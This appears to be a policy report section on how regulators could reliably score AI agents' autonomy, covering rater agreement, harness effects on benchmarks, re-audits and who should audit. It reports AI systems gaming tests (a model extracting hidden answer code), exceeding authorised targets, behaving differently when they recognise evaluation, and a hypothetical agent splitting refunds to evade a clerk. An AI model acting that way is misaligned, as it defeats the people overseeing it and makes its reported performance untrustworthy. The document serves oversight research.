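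A regulator could therefore replace "How direct is the agent's impact?" with several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can pay out money, whether the software holds payments above a certain amount until a person approves them, and whether there is a daily limit. Yan's annotators, who classified tools by their type of action, agreed well on similar questions.

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people judged whether chatbots' responses explicitly referred to a relationship between the human and the AI. They agreed 95.57% of the time, but alpha was only 0.10. Like kappa, alpha can be this low when one answer to a yes-or-no question is much more common than the other. A study of auditors should therefore include enough systems with each answer and report raw agreement as well as alpha.

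A yes-or-no question can be as vague as a scale. Auditors asked "Does a human meaningfully review the payment?" may disagree about what "meaningfully" means. The question "Did the clerk reject at least 40 of 50 false claims?" is much clearer.

Worked examples could settle some of the remaining cases. A rubric might assign level 3 to an agent that pays small refunds alone but waits for a clerk to approve larger ones. Two auditors would then have no reason to disagree about that agent. But they might still disagree about one that pays large refunds immediately and lets a clerk cancel them within an hour.

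The effect of training is harder to estimate. Staufer and colleagues improved their instructions through calibration exercises, in which annotators test a protocol and discuss the results. Few discrepancies remained, but all the annotators followed the improved instructions, so there is no untrained group for comparison. CSET's experiment shows that a written rubric helps, but it doesn't establish whether a training course does.

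### Language models as raters

Language models could apply a rubric to thousands of agents at little cost, and their scores often agree. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.91 for five model judges using a scale from 0 to 10, well above Caban's standard of 0.80 for legal compliance.

But that standard assumes the raters make at least partly independent errors. Suppose five models all rate an agent as highly autonomous whenever its brochure calls it "autonomous", and so misjudge the same 20 out of 100 agents. Their alpha could be a perfect 1 even though a fifth of the scores are wrong. Models from the same company are especially likely to share such errors, because they often have similar training.

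Naik and colleagues used models from one family as judges, and they treat agreement between these judges as evidence of consistency, not as a substitute for agreement with people. They cite research on ten software engineering annotation tasks, in which models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another on some tasks, but much less well on others. In that research, agreement between models predicted their agreement with people, so it is worth measuring. They also cite evidence that models comparing two answers often change their verdict when the order changes.

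Caban used models from Nvidia, Google and Alibaba, which reduces the risk of shared errors but doesn't remove it, since the companies may train their models on much of the same text. A regulator could test for shared bias by giving the models two versions of the same file that differ only in whether the product description is sober or enthusiastic, which should receive identical scores. The regulator could also have experienced auditors score a random sample of the same files without seeing the models' results.

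### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would need about 140 agents. If two auditors rated each one and about half were above the legal threshold, a kappa of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.90. With 30 agents, the interval would be about 0.59 to 1. The sample should include customer-service, purchasing, coding and office agents, many of them close to the threshold. Each provider would supply a copy of its agent that stays unchanged during the study and can't affect real customers.

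Four auditors would rate each agent separately. Two would receive the same prepared folder of source code, instructions, permissions and a sample of activity records. The other two would collect their own evidence from the provider and the deployer, as they would in a real audit. This makes 560 ratings, 20 from each of 28 auditors. None of the auditors should have helped to write the rubric or build the agents, and they should come from several firms, because colleagues may share habits that other auditors don't.

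The auditors would rate one property at a time, in separate sessions, to limit halo effects. They would write down the evidence for each score and could not discuss it until everyone had finished. To test the effect of training, the researchers could randomly assign half the agents to auditors who had practised on worked examples and the other half to auditors who had only read the rubric. Each half would give a less precise estimate, with an interval of about 0.14 on either side of a kappa of 0.80. Language models from several companies could also rate the prepared folders, but the researchers would analyse their scores separately.

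The most important result would be how often two auditors put the same agent on different sides of the threshold. The researchers should also report alpha for each property, and how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between agents, between auditors and between sets of evidence. They would have to choose the standard for success before seeing the data. For example, if the standard were a true kappa above 0.80, the kappa in the sample would have to be about 0.88 to show with reasonable confidence that the auditors had met it.

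A regulator could compare the two groups to learn what to fix. If auditors agreed when they used the prepared folders but not when they collected their own evidence, the law should prescribe what evidence providers and deployers must hand over. If they disagreed even with identical folders, the regulator would have to rewrite the levels or replace them with factual questions. Publishing each auditor's scores would let other researchers check the calculations and try different thresholds.

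## Whether a score survives a new scaffold, prompt or model version

Auditors in a reliability study can test a frozen copy of an agent, but the refund agent in daily use keeps changing. The software firm alters the scaffold, the shop edits its instructions, and the lab releases new models. Whether such an update should change the agent's score depends on what the law regulates.

Whether differences between scaffolds count as measurement error depends on what the legal duty attaches to. They do if it attaches to the model, as under Annex XIII of the AI Act, because the scaffold is then only a means of testing the model. If the duty attaches to the deployed system, the scaffold is part of what the auditor measures. The same model should then score higher in a shop where it issues every refund on its own than in one where a clerk must approve them. An auditor who tested the model in a standard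 scaffold would miss this difference.

The clearest evidence on how scaffolds and model versions affect scores concerns capability, meaning how well a system performs a task. It shows how much capability scores can change, but researchers would have to repeat the experiments to learn how much agenticness scores change.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same OpenAI model, both published on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal interface that is identical for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between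 requests and condenses long conversations.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much a model reasons before it acts. The full results separate the two influences:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
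| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, scores in the two harnesses differ by 36 to 81 points. Changing the effort shifts the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the other. A regulator therefore couldn't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's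 later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its own company's features. Readers easily confuse the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. A statute that named a benchmark but not the harness would allow the same comparison.

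### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published unusually detailed accounts of the errors in one of its own measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has an AI model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

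chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which the curve puts its chance of success at 50%), and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, a model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

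In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently, though a legislator could easily mistake it for a measure of autonomy. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would, and its scaffold may still require approval for every step.

Changing the scaffold had little effect on this measure. In February, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own general-purpose scaffolds and in their developers' commercial coding products. It then redrew random samples from the results many times. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times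 as many tokens barely changed its result.

METR's result may differ from ARC-AGI-3's because METR compared scaffolds that were all adequate, whereas ARC Prize's minimal harness deprived the model of its earlier reasoning. The size of a scaffold effect depends on the comparison. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out that many of the scaffolds they studied would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Across seven benchmarks, Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026), a less established source, reports median gaps of 8 to 31 points between harnesses running the same model. The gaps were smaller where developers' scaffolds had become more alike.

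Even where the scaffolds produced similar time horizons, METR saw differences in behaviour that would matter for agenticness. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering more help, though there was no user. An auditor measuring goal persistence or user involvement might therefore score the same model differently in each scaffold. AM-Bench's experiments on incomplete instructions support this: agents in one scaffold asked for clarification more than twice as often as agents in the other three.

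### Prompts, repeated runs and the choice of tasks

A new scaffold usually brings new prompts too. The standing instructions in Claude Code and Codex are much longer than those in METR's scaffolds and include advice to keep to-do lists, so METR's comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the wording. Wording alone can change results, as when encouragement improved the block towers in Everitt and colleagues' tests. METR also believes that the phrasing of tasks and scaffold prompts affects how often models cheat, but its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol includes no test of this.

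Repeating a test shows how much of a result is luck. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra runs would therefore have added little on about two thirds of the tasks. An auditor with money for 300 runs of the refund agent would usually learn more by testing 50 different complaints six times each than by testing three complaints 100 times each.

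The choice of tasks can affect a score more than anything else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its research agents succeeded by themselves in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A refund agent might handle complaints about late parcels by itself but send most warranty disputes to a clerk, so its score would depend on the mix of complaints.

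Scores can also depend on which language model simulates the customer. Caban cites an experiment in which this choice changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users also asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. Two auditors who used the same complaints but different simulators could therefore get different results.

### How a score can change when the system does not

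The same test results can give very different scores if evaluators disagree about what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
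|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The longest is at least 24 times the shortest, even though the model, the scaffold and the attempts were the same. Auditors of agenticness would face a similar choice. Suppose the refund agent splits a 600-euro refund into three payments to avoid the clerk. A test of capability could count this as a success because the customer got the money, or as a failure because the agent broke the rule. A test of agenticness should record it separately, because it shows how the agent behaves when a limit blocks its goal.

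A mistake in the calculation can also move a score. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had removed a term from its curve-fitting formula that should not have been there. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and METR then tried other defensible choices:

- Leaving out tasks whose text is public cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.
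- Other reasonable curves reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35%.
- Correcting for errors in the estimated human times might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these, often by a factor of two in either direction.

A model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve no longer had to accommodate failures on easy tasks and became steeper. A legal duty that began at 10 hours would have applied to the model based on its real results, but not based on the improved ones.

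Test developers also replace their tasks as models improve. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this collection. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new evaluation for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new evaluation includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that needed judgement than on coding.

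A law that used such a score would have to specify the edition of the test, the scoring rules and the formula. It would also need a rule for handling corrections to them, because a correction could otherwise cause a company to gain or lose a legal duty without changing its product. Before a new edition took effect, a regulator could recalculate stored results under the old and new editions and adjust the threshold.

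### New versions and models that recognise a test

Switching an agent to a new model can change its behaviour without changing its tools. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. If these results carried over to ordinary work, a software firm that switched from Sol to Astra would have an agent that exceeded its limits far less often, but an auditor comparing the agent's permissions before and after the switch would see no difference.

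But a model may behave better in a test because it recognises the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware. These findings don't prove that awareness explains the 0%, but they do mean that an auditor can't take a clean result as proof of how the agent will act with real customers.

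Averaging more test runs does not help, because every run could contain the same bias. An auditor needs some evidence from normal operation. The shop could mix invented complaints with real ones, as with the false claims planted to test the clerk, and block any payment the agent requests for an invented complaint. If the agent consulted the clerk in 30% of difficult cases in the laboratory but in only 10% of comparable invented cases during normal operation, the laboratory score would understate the agent's directness of impact.

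A model can also treat an automated test as a conversation. GPT-5 in Codex apparently did this when it offered to save its changes for a user who wasn't there. An auditor might score such an agent as more dependent on people than it is when it runs unattended.

The effect of a new model version on a score is hardest to trace when nobody announces the update. The software firm rents its model from the laboratory, which could change the model without changing the product name. The shop would then know of no change to report. A contract can require a fixed, dated version, and the firm can rerun a small set of standard complaints every week to detect changes that happen anyway.

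### Dividing the variation among its sources

Regulators need to know where variation in scores comes from, because better training for raters won't remove a difference between scaffolds. They can find out using generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers score many systems under many combinations of conditions and estimate how much of the variance comes from each source. They can then calculate how dependable a score would be if an audit used more raters, scaffolds or prompts.

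Suppose such a study of models gave these variances on a ten-point scale:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between systems | 4 |
| Raters | 1 |
| Scaffolds | 2 |
| Prompts | 1 |
| Everything else, including luck between runs | 1 |

Dependability is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences. With one rater, one scaffold and one prompt, it is:

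4 / (4 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.44

Averaging over several conditions divides each source's variance by the number of conditions. If two raters score every combination of four scaffolds and five prompts, dependability rises to:

4 / (4 + 1/2 + 2/4 + 1/5 + 1/40) = 0.77

This takes 20 test set-ups and 40 ratings for each system, and the result is still below 0.80, Caban's standard for rater agreement in legal compliance. A score that also varies with scaffolds and prompts should arguably meet at least that standard. Using three raters, five scaffolds and four prompts would meet it, but would require 60 ratings for each system.

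Capability tests give a rough idea of the cost and time involved. ARC Prize's twelve results for Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so testing 20 set-ups at the average of $30,000 would cost $600,000, excluding raters' pay. METR needs about a thousand runs and at least one or two weeks to estimate a time horizon. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It did not intend the work to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Tests of a refund agent should be much cheaper, since handling a complaint takes only a few steps.

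Auditors could also save money by designing routine audits differently. Researchers need many overlapping combinations of rater, scaffold and prompt to estimate the variances, but they only have to do that study occasionally. Routine audits could then use a different rater, scaffold and prompt for every rating. Five such ratings would give 4 / (4 + 5/5) = 0.80, the same as the 60 ratings above, provided that the auditors drew the conditions at random from the range relevant to the law.

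A law could instead prescribe one standard scaffold. That would remove the variation due to scaffolds if each scaffold raised or lowered all systems' scores equally, but METR's preliminary results suggest they don't. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Triframe. A standard scaffold would then favour the same companies in every audit, making the scores look more reliable than they were.

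The calculation changes if the law regulates deployed systems. The shop's own scaffold and prompt are then part of what the auditor measures, so their variance counts as real differences between systems. A single rating has a dependability of:

(4 + 2 + 1) / (4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.78

This is about as good as 40 ratings of the model. With two raters who test the agent separately, it rises to 0.88. However, each result applies to only one shop. If a provider sells its agent to a thousand shops that all configure it differently, two ratings per shop add up to 2,000, while rating the provider's model takes only five. A law that regulated deployments would therefore make each audit cheaper and more accurate, but the total cost could be much higher unless the law exempted small deployers or let shops with the same configuration share an audit.

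### When to measure again

Suppose an auditor scores the refund agent in January. In February the provider installs a new model, and the shop raises the limit for unsupervised refunds from 200 to 500 euros. Legislators could use a fixed schedule, a test of how important the change is, or continuous monitoring to decide when the January score expires.

A fixed interval is easy to enforce and lets companies plan the cost. With a yearly audit, though, the refund agent would operate for eleven months on a score measured with a different model and a lower limit. By METR's measure, the best models' time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or more than threefold a year, and growth has been faster since 2024. The refund agent's behaviour won't change at that rate, but the interval has to reflect how quickly its components change. A shorter interval would catch the update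 sooner, but companies would also have to pay for unnecessary audits of systems that hadn't changed.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The refund agent isn't high-risk, so a legislator would have to adapt this test to cover it. Neither February change alters the agent's purpose, and a provider that had planned regular model replacements in its first assessment could argue that it had foreseen the new model.

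An adapted test could be whether a change might move the agent across the threshold. The auditor can answer that for the new limit by reading the settings file. For the new model, someone would first have to measure its behaviour, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary. METR faced this problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged that its earlier conclusions about GPT-5 still held because it found no risk-critical changes in what the model could access, its architecture or its training incentives, but it also measured a new time horizon. The shop can list the agent's tools and permissions, but it would have to get information about training from the laboratory.

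Small changes also add up. If the shop raises its refund limit by 10% ten times, the limit goes from 200 to 519 euros, although no single increase looks substantial. Each version therefore has to be compared with the last one that an auditor scored.

Continuous monitoring can detect changes that nobody reported. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes two layers. The first flags inputs unlike those the system has learned from, and the second shows a human operator enough of the system's internal workings to decide whether to intervene. The framework is designed to catch unreliable output, so it would help when customers begin to send complaints about a new kind of recall. It might not react to the higher refund limit, because the complaints would look the same. Counting the payments the agent makes without the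 clerk would reveal that change within days, but only after the agent had made them.

Monitoring also needs enough cases to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the agent broke the refund policy in 5 of 100 standard complaints before the new model and in 12 of 100 afterwards. The increase is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 15, so chance could explain it. If the rates were the same but each test used 400 complaints, the interval would be about 3 to 11, and the provider would have good reason to order a full audit.

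The shop should combine these rules for the February update. It should revise the permission inventory before applying the new limit, which takes little time and needs no test runs. It should first test the new model on the standard complaints, using a copy of the agent that can't pay anyone, and do a full audit if the results differ by more than the known measurement error. Weekly reruns and payment logs can then catch unannounced changes, and the shop can use a yearly audit to replace test complaints that no longer resemble what customers send.

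## Who should do the measuring

The software firm can rerun the refund agent's standard complaints, and the shop can check its payment logs, because each already has the necessary access. But if a legal duty starts at a certain score, both save money when the agent scores below it. A legislator could instead give the work to the regulator or to an independent assessor, meaning a body other than the provider, deployer or regulator.

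| Who measures | What they can see | What they gain from a low score | Main cost | Who answers for a wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Source code, test results and old versions, but not each shop's settings | Fewer duties and easier sales | Low, if one test covers many customers | The provider |
| Deployer | Instructions, limits, payment records and the clerk's work, but rarely the code | No supervision to pay for | Expertise that small shops lack | The deployer |
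| Independent assessor | Whatever the law or a contract gives access to | Repeat business, if the client chooses the assessor | A fee for every assessment | Often still the client, unless the law makes the assessor liable |
| Regulator | Whatever it can legally demand | Fewer systems to supervise | Public money and specialist staff | The regulator, if a company goes to court |

### Providers and self-classification in the EU

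The best argument for letting providers measure is that they know the most about the product. The software firm can read the scaffold, run a thousand test complaints on a frozen copy and compare the results with those of last year's version. It can do this before the product goes on sale, so shops know their duties in advance. One test can also cover every shop that keeps the standard settings.

The EU's AI Act already relies on providers to classify their own systems, though by intended purpose rather than agenticness. The European Commission's draft guidelines make the provider responsible for deciding whether its system is high-risk, supervised by national market surveillance authorities. A provider that is unsure can ask those authorities or the Commission's help desk.

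Article 6(4) requires a written record when a system has a use listed in Annex III but the provider relies on the exemption in Article 6(3). An example is a program that summarises job applications, if its provider considers this a preparatory task. The provider then has to do three things:

1. Document its reasons before the program goes on the market.
2. Register itself and the program in an EU database.
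3. Give its documentation to a national authority on request.

The Commission's proposal for the AI Omnibus, the 2026 amending law, would have dropped the registration duty. Parliament and the Council kept it after the EU's data protection bodies objected, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removes two items from the registration form, including a short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption. The database will still show that the provider relies on the "preparatory task" condition, but outsiders won't be able to read why.

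An authority can later overrule the provider's classification. Article 80 of the Act (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 80*) requires an authority to evaluate the classification when it has "sufficient reason" to think that an exempt system is high-risk. If it finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must bring the system into compliance. But someone first has to give the authority a reason to look, and the shorter form gives it less information.

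Article 43 determines when an outside body has to examine a high-risk system. These outside bodies are called notified bodies, and they are organisations that a member state has approved to assess products. The rule depends on the type of system:

- **Biometric systems.** The provider can choose between its own internal check and a notified body if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online summary. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.
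- **All other uses in Annex III.** The provider does the check itself. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* states that this procedure does not involve a notified body.
- **Regulated products, such as medical devices.** The provider follows the procedure in the law for that product. The Omnibus makes clear that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. If product law allows self-assessment, the manufacturer can still choose it, provided that it has applied technical standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

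These checks cover whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, but not whether the provider was right to call another system exempt. The provider of a recruitment program can therefore classify it, test it and sell it without any outsider examining it first.

None of the refund agent's uses are listed in Annex III, so its provider doesn't have to write down a classification. A law based on agenticness would need its own record. That record should include the kind of reasoning that the Omnibus removed from the database, because a regulator looking for doubtful scores could learn more from two sentences of reasoning than from the score alone.

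Even an honest provider's interests can influence how it scores its own system. For example, several of Presgraves's ratings of his own companion system depended on an interpretation that favoured the system. A software firm that wants a low score could make equally defensible choices that lower it.

### What only the deployer knows

The provider's score describes the refund agent as the software firm sold it, so it stops applying once a shop changes the refund limit, the instructions or the clerk's role. A law on agenticness has to cover the shops that make such changes, even though many others may leave the settings alone, as most of the developers in Cihon and colleagues' trial did.

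The shop is therefore the best source of information on directness of impact and underspecification. It sets the limits and instructions and can count how many refunds the clerk rejected last month. It would also be responsible for a wrongly refused refund, so measuring would not add an unfamiliar kind of responsibility.

However, the shop may not know whether the scaffold blocks large refunds or only instructs the model to ask first. EU law gives companies a right to such information in limited cases. Under the AI Omnibus, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one can demand technical documentation, a description of known failures and access for testing. The original provider can avoid having to provide these by clearly stating that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A shop that only raises a refund limit has no such right, so it needs a contract clause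 that entitles it to the information.

Small shops also lack the skills to measure goal persistence or interpret a rubric. But a shop with six employees could spend an hour answering factual questions, such as how large a payment the agent can make alone, how much it can pay out in a day, and who can switch it off. The provider could supply a table that converts the answers into a rating for directness of impact. The shop would be responsible for its answers and the provider for the table.

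This division works less well for behaviour. The provider can list the effect of each refund limit in advance, but it can't test every set of instructions a thousand shops might write. A shop that departs from the standard instructions would need a new test or have to accept a cautious default score.

### Independent assessors in recent laws and bills

An independent assessor can apply the same standard to many companies. The shop sees only its own refund agent and the software firm sees only its own products, but an assessor who has examined fifty agents can tell whether the shop's is unusual. Customers and competitors also have more reason to trust an independent assessor's result.

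Illinois has enacted the first US state law that requires such audits for developers of the most advanced AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers will need a yearly audit from 2028 if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

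Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving it. A guide by the technology reseller Carahsoft puts the civil penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

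The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's requirements, such as following its own published safety framework, but does not score autonomy. The closest thing to a judgement of autonomy is in the definition of "catastrophic risk", which includes a large-scale cyberattack, or conduct such as theft or extortion, in which a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An auditor might have to judge whether the framework deals with this risk, but no duty starts at a particular level of oversight. The Act probably doesn't cover the software firm behind the refund agent, but it may cover the laboratory that supplies the firm's model.

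Other American proposals concern auditors without asking them to measure agenticness:

- **The Obernolte–Trahan bill.** The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that this federal bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers. As in Illinois, the duty depends on the kind of developer.
- **California's SB 813 and AB 1405.** In their 2025 versions, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Neither tied a duty to a level of autonomy.
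- **Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act.** The June 2026 draft would have had the Federal Trade Commission register shopping agents and recognise independent certifiers, as Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains. If a certifier found that an agent met its duties to users, a court would presume compliance unless someone proved otherwise.

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* comes closest to covering software like the refund agent. His office's summary of the bill describes an AI agent as making decisions "with minimal human oversight". But a certifier would check loyalty, privacy and record-keeping, and would not have to decide how minimal the oversight is.

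The EU has gone slightly further. The Omnibus includes a list of technology codes, which notified bodies must use when they apply for approval, and one code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The regulation does not define that term. The code applies only to technologies that no other code covers, but another code covers systems built on general-purpose models, as most agents are. Two authorities could therefore disagree about whether a notified body is qualified to assess a particular agent. The choice of code affects who may assess the agent, but not the legal duties that apply to it.

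### Evidence from pollution auditors in Gujarat

Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must hire an auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial conducted with the state's environmental regulator.

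The existing system had strict formal rules. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that submitted inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Yet before the trial, plants told the researchers that they could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was often below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

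The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private audit firms. The researchers randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which covered the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
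4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the agency also repeated measurements at a random sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal standard. Many of the reported values were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less likely to falsely report compliance. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work in both groups, so it did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction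 at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself, but not from a randomised comparison. A legislator who copied only the random assignment of auditors could not count on an 80% reduction.

### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

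Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries. Their findings about the relationship between auditor and client should still transfer well. The Illinois Act forbids a fee that depends on the result, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year. Auditors in Gujarat faced the same pressure, and neither certification nor limits on repeated audits prevented false reports.

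Auditors who rely on judgement can face similar pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake. An agenticness score is more like a credit rating than a pollution reading, because both require the analyst to weigh different kinds of evidence. Weighing evidence also gives an auditor more room to favour a client without consciously lying.

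Repeat measurements are harder to transfer to AI agents because two honest auditors may give the same agent different scores, whereas a technical agency can sample the same chimney and compare two numbers. Suppose each auditor's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale, so the difference between two auditors' scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If one auditor always scores clients' agents one point too low, a regulator needs about 13 repeat audits for an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest auditor. Under Gujarat's limits of 15 audits a year and 20% repeats, that would take more than four years.

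Repeat audits would find errors much faster when auditors record facts. If an auditor records a limit of 200 euros but the settings file for the same version shows 500, one repeat audit is enough to find the error.

The regulator can also look for scores that cluster just below the threshold. If a duty starts at 6 and far more agents score 5.9 than 6.1, some auditors may be lowering scores to help their clients. This is only a warning sign, since providers may have legitimately redesigned their agents to stay below the threshold.

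Gujarat had many audit firms that could do the same routine test, so random assignment was practical. A regulator might find only a few firms able to examine an advanced agent, and some of them may also sell advice to the agent's provider. Random assignment would be easier for refund agents, because assessing them requires less specialised knowledge.

### What regulators can do, and with which staff

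A regulator has the strongest claim to neutrality because it has no client. It can also demand evidence that a company would not show a private auditor. If a single team applies one standard, no company is disadvantaged by being assigned a stricter auditor than its competitors. A company can also take the regulator to court if the result is wrong.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code. These powers could help it judge a model's autonomy, but they don't cover the instructions or refund limit a shop gives the model.

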